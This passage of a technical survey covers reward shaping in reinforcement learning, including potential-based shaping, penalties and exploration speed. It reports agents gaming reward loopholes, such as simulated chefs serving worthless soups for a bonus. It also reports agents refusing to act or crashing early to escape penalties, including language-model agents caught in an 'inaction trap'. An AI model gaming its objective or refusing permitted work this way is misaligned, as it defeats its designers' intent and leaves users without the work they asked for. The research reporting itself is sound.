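The courier robot shows why this works. If it reappears at the depot with a new parcel after each delivery, the detour earns 10 every seven steps for as long as the robot keeps working. The greeting bonus needed to stop deliveries then rises from 0.094 to 1.39 at γ = 0.99, and from 0.53 to 1.02 at γ = 0.9, because deliveries now earn repeated rewards, as greetings do.

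The remedy worked less well in further experiments, where the agent mainly updated its estimates for states near its current position, as many practical algorithms do. These agents performed worse on the continuing task than agents that updated every state equally, apparently because generous feedback again caused problems. They still did better than on the version that ended at the goal, although only one of the two differences was statistically significant.

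### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle agent earned a reward for approaching the goal and paid nothing for moving away. Ng and colleagues found a general way to make it pay. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which might be high near the goal and low far from it. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen gives a small example with no discounting. A bicycle stands on the first of four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Every step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. The designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. Riding one position forward now gives 2 and riding back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. Repeating this forever gives more total reward than any finite reward at the goal.

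The designer can fix this by giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 in total, as it did before the designer added anything. Riding straight to the goal earns 106 instead of the original 97, and the extra 9 is the goal's potential minus the starting position's.

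The general proof consists of writing out the sum. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential appears twice, first with a plus sign and then with a minus sign, and both times with the same discount. Everything in between cancels, and after n steps the sum is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The cancellation happens on every path, so the result holds however likely each path is and whatever the rules of the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops a formal analogy with physics, where the work done by a conservative force such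 as gravity depends only on the two ends of a path.

In terms of Q-values, the result is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ belongs to the training reward. The same number comes off every action in a state, so the differences between actions do not change. Klassen points out that the identity holds for any policy and not just the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the training reward is just as nearly optimal for the original reward. This matters in practice, because training seldom produces a perfectly optimal agent. The mathematics is older than reinforcement learning's use of it. Course notes on reward shaping (2025) trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

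Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave the discount factor out of the formula. This omission can make loops rewarding again. Take two neighbouring states, A with a potential of 2 and B with a potential of 5, and let γ be 0.9. With the correct formula, moving from A to B gives a bonus of 2.5 and moving back gives a penalty of 3.2. An agent that starts at A and moves back and forth forever receives a discounted total of −2. If it stays at A, it loses 0.2 on every step, which also adds up to −2 after discounting. Without the discount factor in the formula, the bonus and penalty are both 3, but the penalty comes a step later and is discounted more. Moving back and forth is then worth 1.58, while staying at A is worth 0.

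Even with the correct formula, single steps within a loop can earn a reward. The agent receives 2.5 every time it moves from A to B. The guarantee applies to an agent that adds up all future rewards using the same discount factor as the formula, not to one that considers only the next reward.

The designer still has to choose the potentials. Ng and colleagues suggest basing them on distance or subgoals. In one of their grid worlds, each step gave a reward of −1 and a move succeeded with probability 0.8. They estimated that the agent would need about 1/0.8 steps for each cell of distance, so they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before heading for the goal, and the potential rose with each flag it picked up. Both potentials are estimates of how much reward the agent can still expect. If the estimate were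 perfect, the best action in every state would have an expected training reward of exactly 0 and every worse action a negative one, so an agent that considered only its next reward would behave optimally. A designer who knew the exact values would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate still provides some of the same information.

### What the necessity result means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. They write that adding any reward that is not potential-based may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. In Parr's words, for any such reward "there will exist" a task in which it changes the optimal policy. It may still leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular task.

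A greeting bonus of 0.3 is not potential-based, but it doesn't change the courier's choice, because 10b = 3 is less than 5.31. With the same bonus in a town where the route to the customer takes 13 steps or more, the robot never delivers. A designer who knows the task can therefore use bonuses that would be dangerous in other tasks. Designers usually turn to reinforcement learning because they lack this knowledge, and without it they can rely only on potential-based bonuses and trivial changes such as rescaling every reward.

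When the task is known, more changes to the reward preserve the optimal policies than potential-based shaping alone allows. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) uses some of this freedom to construct added rewards that preserve the optimal policies but are not potential-based.

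### The end of an episode

The proof left a term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which disappears only if the task goes on forever. When an episode ends in state sₙ, the agent keeps that amount, and its actions determine which state that is. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows with a very small example how this can reverse a decision. From one state, with a potential of 0, the agent can move to either of two end states:

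| | Original reward | Potential | Training reward at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First end state | 0 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Second end state | 100 | 10 | 109 |

The second is clearly better, but the agent goes to the first, and would do so at any discount factor above about 0.10.

The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The training rewards then become 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the added reward on the last step, but found that this was not enough, because the states just before the end can also have different potentials, and the agent would then keep those.

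The rule also covers episodes that run out of time. If a robot's training run stops after 400 steps, the state the robot is in then counts as an end state and needs a potential of zero, even if the same state keeps its ordinary potential in the middle of another run. The goal in Klassen's bicycle task can have a potential of 9 because every episode ends there, so every policy receives the same extra 9.

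### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent can get the whole effect of potential-based shaping without any added reward. Q-learning starts from a table of initial estimates, often all zero. If the estimate for every action in state s starts at Φ(s) instead, an agent that receives only the original reward learns as if it had started from zero and received the added rewards.

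Suppose both agents move from A to B in the earlier example, with an original reward of 0. The error in the first agent's estimate is the added reward of 2.5, since the other terms are zero. The error in the second agent's estimate is 0.9 × 5 − 2, which is also 2.5. If both correct half the error, the first agent's estimate rises from 0 to 1.25 and the second's from 2 to 3.25. They still differ by 2, the potential of A. Wiewiora proves by induction that as long as the two agents have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, and their estimates for any state always differ by its potential.

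They will also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on differences between the Q-values in a state. This is true of most common methods, including always taking the best action, taking the best action except for an occasional random one, and the exponential rule from the discussion of temperature. For tasks with a manageable number of distinct states, Wiewiora therefore advises using the potentials as the table's starting values instead of adding rewards. Shaping may still offer some benefit when states vary continuously and the agent must estimate values with a formula or a neural network.

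The equivalence also explains why potential-based shaping is safe. The potentials act as a first guess about the value of each state, and enough experience corrects a wrong guess. A bad guess can still waste a lot of time. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial estimates are too low, the time the agent needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are too high and outcomes are not random, the time grows only polynomially.

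### Why potential-based shaping cannot forbid anything

An added reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged cannot prevent behaviour that the task rewards. Suppose the courier's designer tries to protect the flower bed with a potential of −5 for standing in it and 0 everywhere else. The robot enters the bed on step 2 and receives 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, which would be more than enough to deter it on its own. But on step 3 it leaves the bed to deliver the parcel and receives +5. Discounted to the start, the penalty and the bonus are each 4.05, so they cancel. The short route is still worth 8.10, and the robot still takes it.

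The greeting bonus also cancels out. If the potential is 1 once the robot has greeted a customer, and 0 before that and at the end of the episode, the greeting earns 0.9. The robot then loses 0.1 on every step until delivery, when it loses 1. The discounted total is exactly zero, and the greeting takes a step. If the robot never delivers, the small losses alone add up to the full bonus. This removes the loop, along with any reason to greet customers.

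Potential-based shaping therefore suits a designer who only wants to speed up learning. A designer who wants different behaviour, such as greeting people or leaving flowers intact, has to give up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Shaping would not have helped in the boat race either, because the loop was already optimal or close to it under the game's own score.

Some methods convert an existing bonus into a form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* does this for exploration bonuses, which often depend on everything the agent has seen so far, not just its current state. One way to cancel such bonuses is to let the agent collect them and subtract the total on the last step. Like any delayed penalty, the subtraction has to grow with the delay, so it can become enormous in a long episode. Other methods attach potentials to actions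 as well as states. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* explains that the agent must then remove the effect of these potentials from its learned Q-values, or the action it chooses may no longer be the best one for the original task. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this kind of conversion, once thought to work for any bonus, can alter the optimal policy.

### Repairing bonuses in cooperative games

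When several agents share a task, potential-based shaping has a similar guarantee. It preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Most practical bonuses reward events that tend to come before success and have no such guarantee. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) looked for a way to find and correct the bad incentives in such bonuses.

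The main test was Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two chefs cook and deliver soup. In the layout called Forced Coordination, a counter separates the chefs, so one has to pass ingredients and dishes to the other. The original objective rewards only the delivery of a three-onion soup, which earns 20. Agents trained on that reward alone never delivered a valid soup, so they needed some form of guidance. The simulator's built-in bonuses are 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish when it is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup.

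The last of these has a loophole, because in the version Urgun and Gungor used, a chef can start cooking before the recipe is complete, and the bonus of 5 does not depend on what is in the soup. Agents trained with the built-in bonuses exploited this. In 150 test episodes they delivered 407 soups. All were worthless, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

Urgun and Gungor measured the incentive directly by replaying a recorded moment from the game twice in the simulator, once with a chef performing the action and once with both chefs standing still. The difference between the two training rewards shows whether the reward function favours the action at that moment. The difference was +5 for picking up a worthless soup. It was 0 for starting to cook an incomplete one, so the chefs had no incentive to wait for more onions. Given these measurements, a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rewrote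 the reward function and tested its changes in short training runs. The choice of which version to keep depended only on the original objective.

| Reward function | Reward for picking up a worthless soup, compared with standing still | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Penalties for worthless soups | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| Shared credit for adding ingredients | +0.01 | 110.7 |
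| Pickup incentive corrected | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Credit for the supplier when a chef collects a valid soup | −0.01 | 128.7 |

Each return comes from a single training run, so the small differences near the bottom mean little. In the second row, after the language model removed the loophole, the chefs stopped making worthless soups but didn't make good ones either. The big improvement came with the third version, which shared the credit for adding ingredients and gave a small penalty for holding a dish too early.

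Sharing the credit mattered because one chef had to pass ingredients across the counter to the other. The built-in bonus goes only to the cook, who adds the ingredient to the pot, and the supplier gets nothing. Urgun and Gungor tested the effect of sharing the credit on its own. Their final reward function gave the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5 for each useful ingredient in the pot. When they gave all 6 to the cook and changed nothing else, the average return fell by 67.7, to 0.4, and the number of useful ingredients reaching the pot fell from 13.8 per episode to 2.1. The team still earned the same bonus for each ingredient, but the supplier no longer got a share. Who gets the credit matters only when each agent learns from its own reward rather than the team's total.

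Over five new training runs for each method, the repaired reward function reached an average return of 87.2. A hand-written reward that split the built-in bonuses equally between the chefs reached 65.6, and a language model with the same tools but without the incentive measurements reached 37.3. The advantage over the hand-written reward is uncertain, with a 95% interval of −8.8 to 50.3 for the difference. With twice as much training, the alternatives came closer to the repaired reward's return. Urgun and Gungor ran each search for a reward function only once. They also had to design the measurements for each task themselves, which requires knowing in advance which events are worthless.

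Their third task shows that a reward can have the potential-based form and still steer agents badly while they learn. Two agents had to collect food on a grid, and it took both of them to collect each item. The hand-written reward was a discounted difference in each agent's distance to its nearest food. It gave an agent an average of 0.056 for approaching that food even when this took the team further from the item both could reach soonest. Agents learned faster with this reward than with the original one but ended up no better, completing the task in 43% of episodes, compared with 46% for the original. The repaired version penalised such moves by 0.010 and gave more for progress towards the shared item. Agents trained with it completed the task in 75% of episodes.

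## Penalties for bad actions: refusal, early exit and narrow margins

An agent can find unintended ways to avoid a penalty, just as it can find unintended ways to collect a bonus. It may stop doing the task, or end the episode early to avoid further penalties. It may also learn to pass so close to a danger that a small change in conditions causes an accident.

### Refusal to act

The courier robot with the slippery detour stayed in its depot once the penalty passed 59.05, because any useful trip risked incurring it. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) reports the same behaviour in simulated walkers that learn to reach a destination without bumping into each other. By default, arriving earns 10 and a collision subtracts 0.05. When 12 walkers crossed a circle, they navigated best with a collision penalty of about 0.05. In another test, with 50 walkers in two intersecting corridors,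 the researchers raised the penalty as far as 20, at which point the success rate fell and most walkers stood still.

The penalty of 20 gave the best result on energy use, one of the study's main measures. This measure adds to the total for walkers who fail to arrive, but with a short time limit it added less than the energy needed to walk there. In other versions, one group walked efficiently to its destination while the other never moved. Energy use again looked excellent, but the success rate levelled off at 50%.

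It is unclear whether standing still was the best policy under a penalty of 20 or whether training just got stuck there. The courier robot shows how an agent can get stuck. Suppose the penalty for entering the flower bed is 20. A skilled robot slips into the bed on 10% of its detours, so a delivery is worth 3.51 on average and the robot should set out. A beginner that slips half the time can expect −3.69, which is worse than staying in the depot. If it stays there, it gets no practice and never becomes skilled enough for deliveries to be worthwhile.

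In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) discuss the argument against heavy collision penalties for self-driving cars that the algorithm may correctly learn that its current driving is too dangerous, and then stop driving. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its full value as the driving improves.

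Refusal can also be the right choice, and the size of the penalty determines when. Leaving discounting aside, staying parked and setting out are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return and p is the probability of a successful trip. If success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −90, then p is 0.9, and the car should refuse any trip with more than a 10% chance of a crash. To make it refuse at one crash in a million trips, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at about 10 million.

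Knox and colleagues applied this test to reward functions from published research on autonomous driving. Of the nine they could check, seven gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. Even the strictest favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.) A designer who lowers the penalty until the car starts to move may therefore end up with a reward function that favours very dangerous driving.

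Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, studied refusal in language models that carry out tasks such as system administration and customer service. Their training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that earned more than the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all receive the same reward for success, and the model learns nothing from it. A penalty for breaking rules still gives the attempts different total rewards. Since the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stop acting, the model increasingly does nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. When they trained with a penalty and no reward for success, task success fell to zero in every training run.

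Li and Shi recommend penalising specific forbidden actions, such as deleting files, rather than lack of progress, because an agent penalised for unproductive steps can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. The reward for success must remain the main reason to act. They also add a bonus for the permitted alternative to each forbidden action, and a few scripted demonstrations so that the model has tried the alternative at least once. Without the bonuses and demonstrations, training did not reliably produce models that both succeeded and followed the rules.

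They tested a penalty of this kind on TerminalBench, where a model types real commands into a computer. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the model was not safer merely because it did less. However, the model was small and solved only 9.7% of the tasks with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the penalty would affect the success rate of a model that usually succeeds. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) describes refusal in question answering too, where penalties for errors can lead a language model to abstain from every question.

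Some designers reward the agent for moving. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car-like robot earns 500 for escaping from a dead end and loses 100 for a collision and 500 for a crash. It also earns a small reward on every step for driving or turning, which discourages it from freezing. If this repeatable bonus were large compared with the reward for escaping, the robot could learn to keep collecting it instead of escaping.

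Other reward functions penalise the agent for standing still. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) describes a ship-steering agent that receives a reward of −2,000 for a collision. Under the first version of its reward function, a ship that stopped in a safe place would have received zero reward. The designers therefore subtracted a constant on every step, chosen so that a ship on course with no obstacles nearby receives zero reward at a tenth of its top speed.

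### Early exit

A penalty on every step encourages an agent to move, but also to end the episode as quickly as possible. If failure ends the episode, failing may incur the smallest total penalty.

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the standard illustration, a grid four squares wide and three high. A robot starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square directly below it is an exit with a reward of −1. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, to the left of it with probability 0.1, and to the right of it with probability 0.1. A robot that hits a wall stays where it is. Rewards are not discounted, and every square except the exits gives the same step reward.

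| Step reward | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Go the long way round from the square below the risky one, but accept a small risk elsewhere |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

Other policies are optimal in the gaps between these ranges. The penalty for the bad exit is 1 in every row, so the differences come entirely from the step reward.

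The first row shows the early exit. From the start, the −1 exit is four moves away and the +1 exit is five. If moves never slipped, choosing the +1 exit would earn the robot 2 more but take one extra step, so it would choose the −1 exit once the penalty per step exceeded 2. With slips, the extra distance takes more than one step on average, and the robot already heads for the −1 exit at a penalty of about 1.63 per step.

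When the step penalty is very small, the robot's best move in the square beside the −1 exit is to push against the wall on the opposite side. Four times out of five it stays where it is, and otherwise it slips up or down, so it cannot slip into the exit. It needs five attempts on average to leave the square, for a total penalty of at most 0.11, whereas moving up directly would carry a 10% chance of slipping into the −1 exit. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, concludes more generally that the milder the conditions, the more cautious the best policy becomes.

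*Imagined Potential Games* (2024) reports early exits among simulated robots that have to pass one another in tight spaces. In a single-file hallway, one robot may have to back up to let another through, and it loses reward on every step it spends backing up. When the collision penalty was too small, robots collided to escape these losses. When the penalty was too large, they stayed unnecessarily far from obstacles. Refusal also occurred in this project, with robots staying put when the reward for moving towards the goal was smaller than the penalty for the energy used.

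The designers stopped the early exits by giving every surviving robot a reward of at least 0.01 per step. This need not keep the robots from finishing. At γ = 0.99, collecting 0.01 per step forever gives a discounted total of only 1, so a robot still gains by reaching a goal worth much more than that.

A designer can calculate how large the penalty for failure must be. With a step penalty of 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that goes on forever without reaching the goal accumulates a discounted total penalty of 100. Any failure penalty above 100 therefore removes the reason to fail early. If the failure penalty is 50, failing immediately is better than going on for 69 or more steps without a reward. An agent that has just begun to learn and has never found the goal may expect to go on that long. Step penalties can help such an agent explore, but only if failing is not an easier way to escape them.

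### Traps that do not end the episode

Sometimes failure leaves the agent stuck. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) considers traps such as staircases for indoor robots and steep slopes for outdoor ones, in tasks where reaching the goal matters more than reaching it quickly. It compares a reward for reaching the goal with a penalty for every action taken before reaching it. With the action penalty and no discounting, the plan with the highest expected reward is certain to reach the goal if any plan is. With discounting, neither kind of reward guarantees this.

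For example, suppose a robot can reach its goal in three steps by passing the top of a staircase, with a 10% chance of falling down it and never getting out. The safe route takes ten steps.

| Reward | Past the stairs | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at the goal, γ = 0.9 | 7.29 | 3.87 |
| −1 per action, γ = 0.9 | −3.44 | −6.51 |
| −1 per action, no discounting | −∞ | −10 |

The robot takes the safe route only in the last case. Without discounting, a robot at the bottom of the stairs loses 1 per step forever, so even a tiny chance of falling outweighs any time saved. At γ = 0.9, a robot stuck there forever loses a discounted total of only 10. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the safe route better in this example, but if the chance of falling were 1%, the robot would go past the stairs again.

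Koenig and Liu explain that discounting makes an agent behave as if it were optimistic about risk. At γ = 0.9, an even chance of arriving in 1 step or 19 is worth 5.75, while a certain arrival in 10 steps is worth 3.87, although both take 10 steps on average. Removing the discount from a goal reward would end this optimism, but the agent would have no reason to hurry. With an action penalty and no discounting, the agent puts arrival first and still prefers the faster of two safe routes.

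This result depends on the penalties continuing after the fall. Suppose the designer ends each simulated episode when the robot falls, to save computing time. The total penalty is then at most 3 for going past the stairs, compared with 10 for the safe route, so the robot goes past the stairs. The reward per action is the same as before, but falling now ends the episode early and lets the robot avoid further penalties.

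### Narrow margins

An agent may complete its task and avoid every penalty in training, yet still learn a fragile policy. For example, a penalty for touching an obstacle is zero whether a robot passes one millimetre or one metre away. If each step also reduces the reward, the best path is short and only just misses the obstacle. The robot will then hit the obstacle if it is slightly larger than the one in training.

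Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured this with a simulated robot arm. The tip of the arm had to reach a goal past two upright pillars, and at least one pillar always stood in the direct path. The policy received no information about the pillars. It could learn their usual positions from experience, since these were the same in every episode, but each pillar also drifted by up to 15 mm. The pillars had a radius of 30 mm in training and up to 55 mm in testing.

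The reward function combined a penalty for distance from the goal, a bonus of 5 for arrival, a small bonus for progress, a step cost of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. (The arm could pass through the pillars, so a collision did not end the episode.) One version added a penalty for being near a pillar. At a distance of d millimetres from the surface, this penalty was

1.5 × ((80 − d) / 80)²

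and beyond 80 mm it was zero. It was 1.5 at the surface, 0.375 at 40 mm and 0.09 at 60 mm, so the arm could earn more by moving further away even when it was not touching anything. This is not potential-based shaping. Hao intended it to change the optimal policy.

Raising the collision penalty is an alternative to adding a proximity penalty, so Hao also trained policies with a collision penalty of 5 or 10 and no proximity penalty. Below, safe success means reaching the goal without touching a pillar, and clearance means the smallest distance from a pillar's surface at the training radius.

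| Added penalties | Training runs | Clearance | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision 0.2 and proximity | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

All four versions looked much the same with the pillars used in training, so an evaluation under training conditions would not have revealed the problem. With the widest pillars, the policies trained with the proximity penalty were far safer. In this task, what Hao penalised mattered more than the size of the penalty. Multiplying the collision penalty by 50 added less than 8 mm of clearance, while a proximity penalty that never exceeded 1.5 per pillar added 38 mm.

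A collision penalty gives the arm an incentive to keep its distance only where it might touch a pillar by accident. The pillars' drift creates some risk of this, which may be why the penalty of 10 had a partial effect. This penalty reduced collisions in the training conditions from 6.5% of episodes to 1.0%, and three of the ten policies kept more than 20 mm away. But no pillar in training was wider than 30 mm, so even a very large penalty gave the arm no incentive to allow for a wider one.

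The arm did not learn to adapt to wider pillars with the proximity penalty either. The policy could not sense the pillars, so it followed the same path to a given goal whatever their size, and each extra millimetre of radius reduced the clearance by a millimetre. Increasing the radius by 25 mm, to 55 mm, reduced the average clearance from 47.9 mm to 22.9 mm.

Hao ran several controls to find which part of the reward was responsible. Removing the bonus for progress made little difference, with safe success at 88.3% for the widest pillars. The reward with the proximity penalty also penalised passing over the top of the pillars. When Hao kept this second penalty and removed only the proximity penalty, clearance fell to 8.4 mm and safe success with the widest pillars fell to 7.5%. Including the pillars' positions and sizes in the policy's input did not help much by itself. Such policies still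 collided in 83.1% of episodes with the widest pillars when trained without the proximity penalty, compared with at most 1.2% when trained with it. The proximity penalty also helped with two other learning algorithms, raising safe success with the widest pillars from 5% or less to about 85%.

The wider margin made the arm's path about 19% longer, at 0.57 m instead of 0.48 m. In the training conditions, the arm neither collided nor reached the goal in 5.7% of episodes, mostly when the goal was at the far edge of the area. With each of the two other algorithms, the arm failed to learn to reach the goal reliably in 2 of 20 training runs with the proximity penalty.

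Hao tested only two larger collision penalties in full, with ten runs each, and does not rule out that an even larger one would work. Hao also did not train the arm with pillars of different sizes, which would have given it experience of wider ones, or try methods that set an explicit limit on risk. The study covers one simulated task with a fixed layout, and collisions are checked only at the tip of the arm.

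Another important limitation is that the arm could pass through the pillars. Hao allowed this because, in preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, policies without the proximity penalty came to collide in every episode. Hao treats this as a failure to learn, and early exit is a plausible cause. At the study's default settings, a step that leaves the arm 0.3 m from the goal brings a penalty of 0.35, apart from any bonus for progress, while a collision brings a penalty of 0.2. An arm that has not yet learned to reach the goal could therefore reduce its total penalty by hitting a pillar and ending the episode.

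The results still depended on the size of the proximity penalty. When Hao halved its weight, clearance fell to 25 mm and safe success with the widest pillars fell to 51.8%. Doubling the weight raised clearance to 67.8 mm and almost eliminated collisions, but 3 of the 10 policies rarely or never reached the goal, even with the pillars used in training.

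## How added rewards affect the speed and stability of learning

Hao's failed training runs suggest that a reward function can favour the right behaviour and still be hard to learn from. An agent may take thousands of times longer to learn the same optimal policy from one reward function than from another.

### Goal rewards and step costs

The simplest reward for a task with a goal is 1 on arrival and 0 on every other step. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) notes that this reward is trivial to define but makes the usual methods of random exploration highly inefficient. A designer could instead give a reward of −1 for every step until the agent arrives. If actions have deterministic outcomes, both rewards make the shortest route optimal. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*,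 proved that penalising each action is enough to keep an agent without prior knowledge from needing a number of steps exponential in the size of the task. Earlier researchers had concluded that such an agent might need that many.

Suppose the courier robot has to find a customer in a building of ten rooms in a row. Room 1 has a single door, to room 2. Every other room has two identical doors, one leading onward and one leading back to room 1. The onward door of room 10 leads to the customer. The robot uses Q-learning and starts with an estimate of 0 for every door. It always takes the door with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random.

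When the only reward is for arrival, the robot's estimates stay at 0 until it first finds the customer, so it wanders at random until it happens to pick the onward door nine times in a row. Adding a penalty for each step gives every door the robot tries a negative estimate, while untried doors stay at 0. The next time the robot enters a room with one untried door, it takes that door.

| Rooms | Goal reward: average steps to first arrival | Step cost: most steps to first arrival |
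|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,534 | 154 |
| 20 | 1,572,862 | 609 |
| 30 | about 1.6 billion | 1,364 |

The last column assumes no discounting and a robot that completely replaces its old estimate for a door after going through it. The robot always takes the best door, so the old estimate is the value of the room it leaves. The new estimate is −1 plus the value of the room it enters. Over a whole journey these room values cancel, so the number of steps the robot takes equals the total fall in its estimates. But no door's estimate can fall further below zero than the number of steps on the shortest route to the customer through that door. In the ten-room building, these numbers add up to 154 across all 19 doors.

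In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons report that the number of steps this kind of agent needs to reach the goal grows at most in proportion to n³, where n is the number of states. They also describe a layout in which any agent that starts without knowing what its actions do can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, so no such agent has a worst case that grows more slowly. An agent that builds a map can still do better in particular layouts, including one where its steps grow in proportion to n² while those of Q-learning can grow in proportion to n³.

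### The role of the starting estimates

A step cost works because the starting estimates of 0 are too optimistic. Raising the estimates instead has a similar effect. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, worked out where the boundary lies. An agent that receives r on every step and never reaches the goal has a return of r / (1 − γ). If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update of an action that leads to another unvisited state gives

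Q₀ + α(1 − γ) × [r / (1 − γ) − Q₀]

If Q₀ is above r / (1 − γ), the estimated value of an action falls when the agent tries it, so the agent explores systematically. If the two are equal, the agent wanders at random, like the robot with the goal reward. If Q₀ is lower, the estimated value rises when the agent tries an action, so the agent repeats actions and moves in loops. So if estimates start at 0, a small bonus on every step slows exploration, even in a task where it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

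Matignon and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a maze of 20 by 20 squares. When the estimates started above the boundary, the mouse found the cheese sooner in the early trials. In later trials it took more steps than a mouse that had started with random wandering, because it was still exploring. With estimates below the boundary, the mouse took so long that the researchers left the results out. They also describe a mouse whose reward was minus the squared distance to the cheese. After a few trials it got stuck in dead ends near the cheese, because the way out led through squares with lower estimates.

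These agents keep a separate estimate for every state and action. In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) argue that the same reasoning applies to neural networks. Subtracting a constant from every reward makes the network's starting estimates too high, which encourages exploration. In a small maze, this worked better than a bonus for rarely visited states. Adding a constant makes the agent cautious about actions it has not seen, which helps when it must learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot test its guesses.

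*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) disputes the claim that optimistic starting values work with neural networks. A network uses the same parameters for all states, so lowering its estimate for a visited state may also lower its estimates for unvisited ones, removing the optimism before it leads the agent to explore them. The paper's method instead adds a separate bonus to each Q-value and shrinks that bonus as the agent repeats the action. The two positions are partly compatible, because subtracting a constant from every reward keeps lowering the estimates of visited states throughout training, whereas a high starting value acts only once.

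Adding a constant may also change which policy is best in tasks that can end early. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) deals with this by adding a reward at the end of each episode, equal to the negative rewards the agent would have received if it had continued until the time limit. The agent then gains nothing by stopping early. Because what counts as an optimistic starting value depends on the size of a game's rewards, the method also divides all rewards by the first nonzero reward the agent receives.

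### The action gap and the subjective discount

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, looked for properties that make a reward function quick to learn from. They used the textbook grid with the +1 and −1 exits and generated about 10 million reward functions at random, with a reward between −1 and 1 for each square. The intended policy was optimal for about 5,000 of these. The researchers trained an agent on each of the 5,000 for 10,000 steps and counted the steps on which its preferred action was the intended one. The counts differed widely, even though all of these reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the end.

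One property they examined is the action gap, the difference in Q-value between the best action and the next best. When the gap is large, small errors in the estimates do not change the agent's choice. The other is what they call the subjective discount, the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy is still optimal. If it is low, the agent can find the right action without looking far ahead. Reward functions with a low subjective discount were generally faster to learn from, although the relationship was loose.

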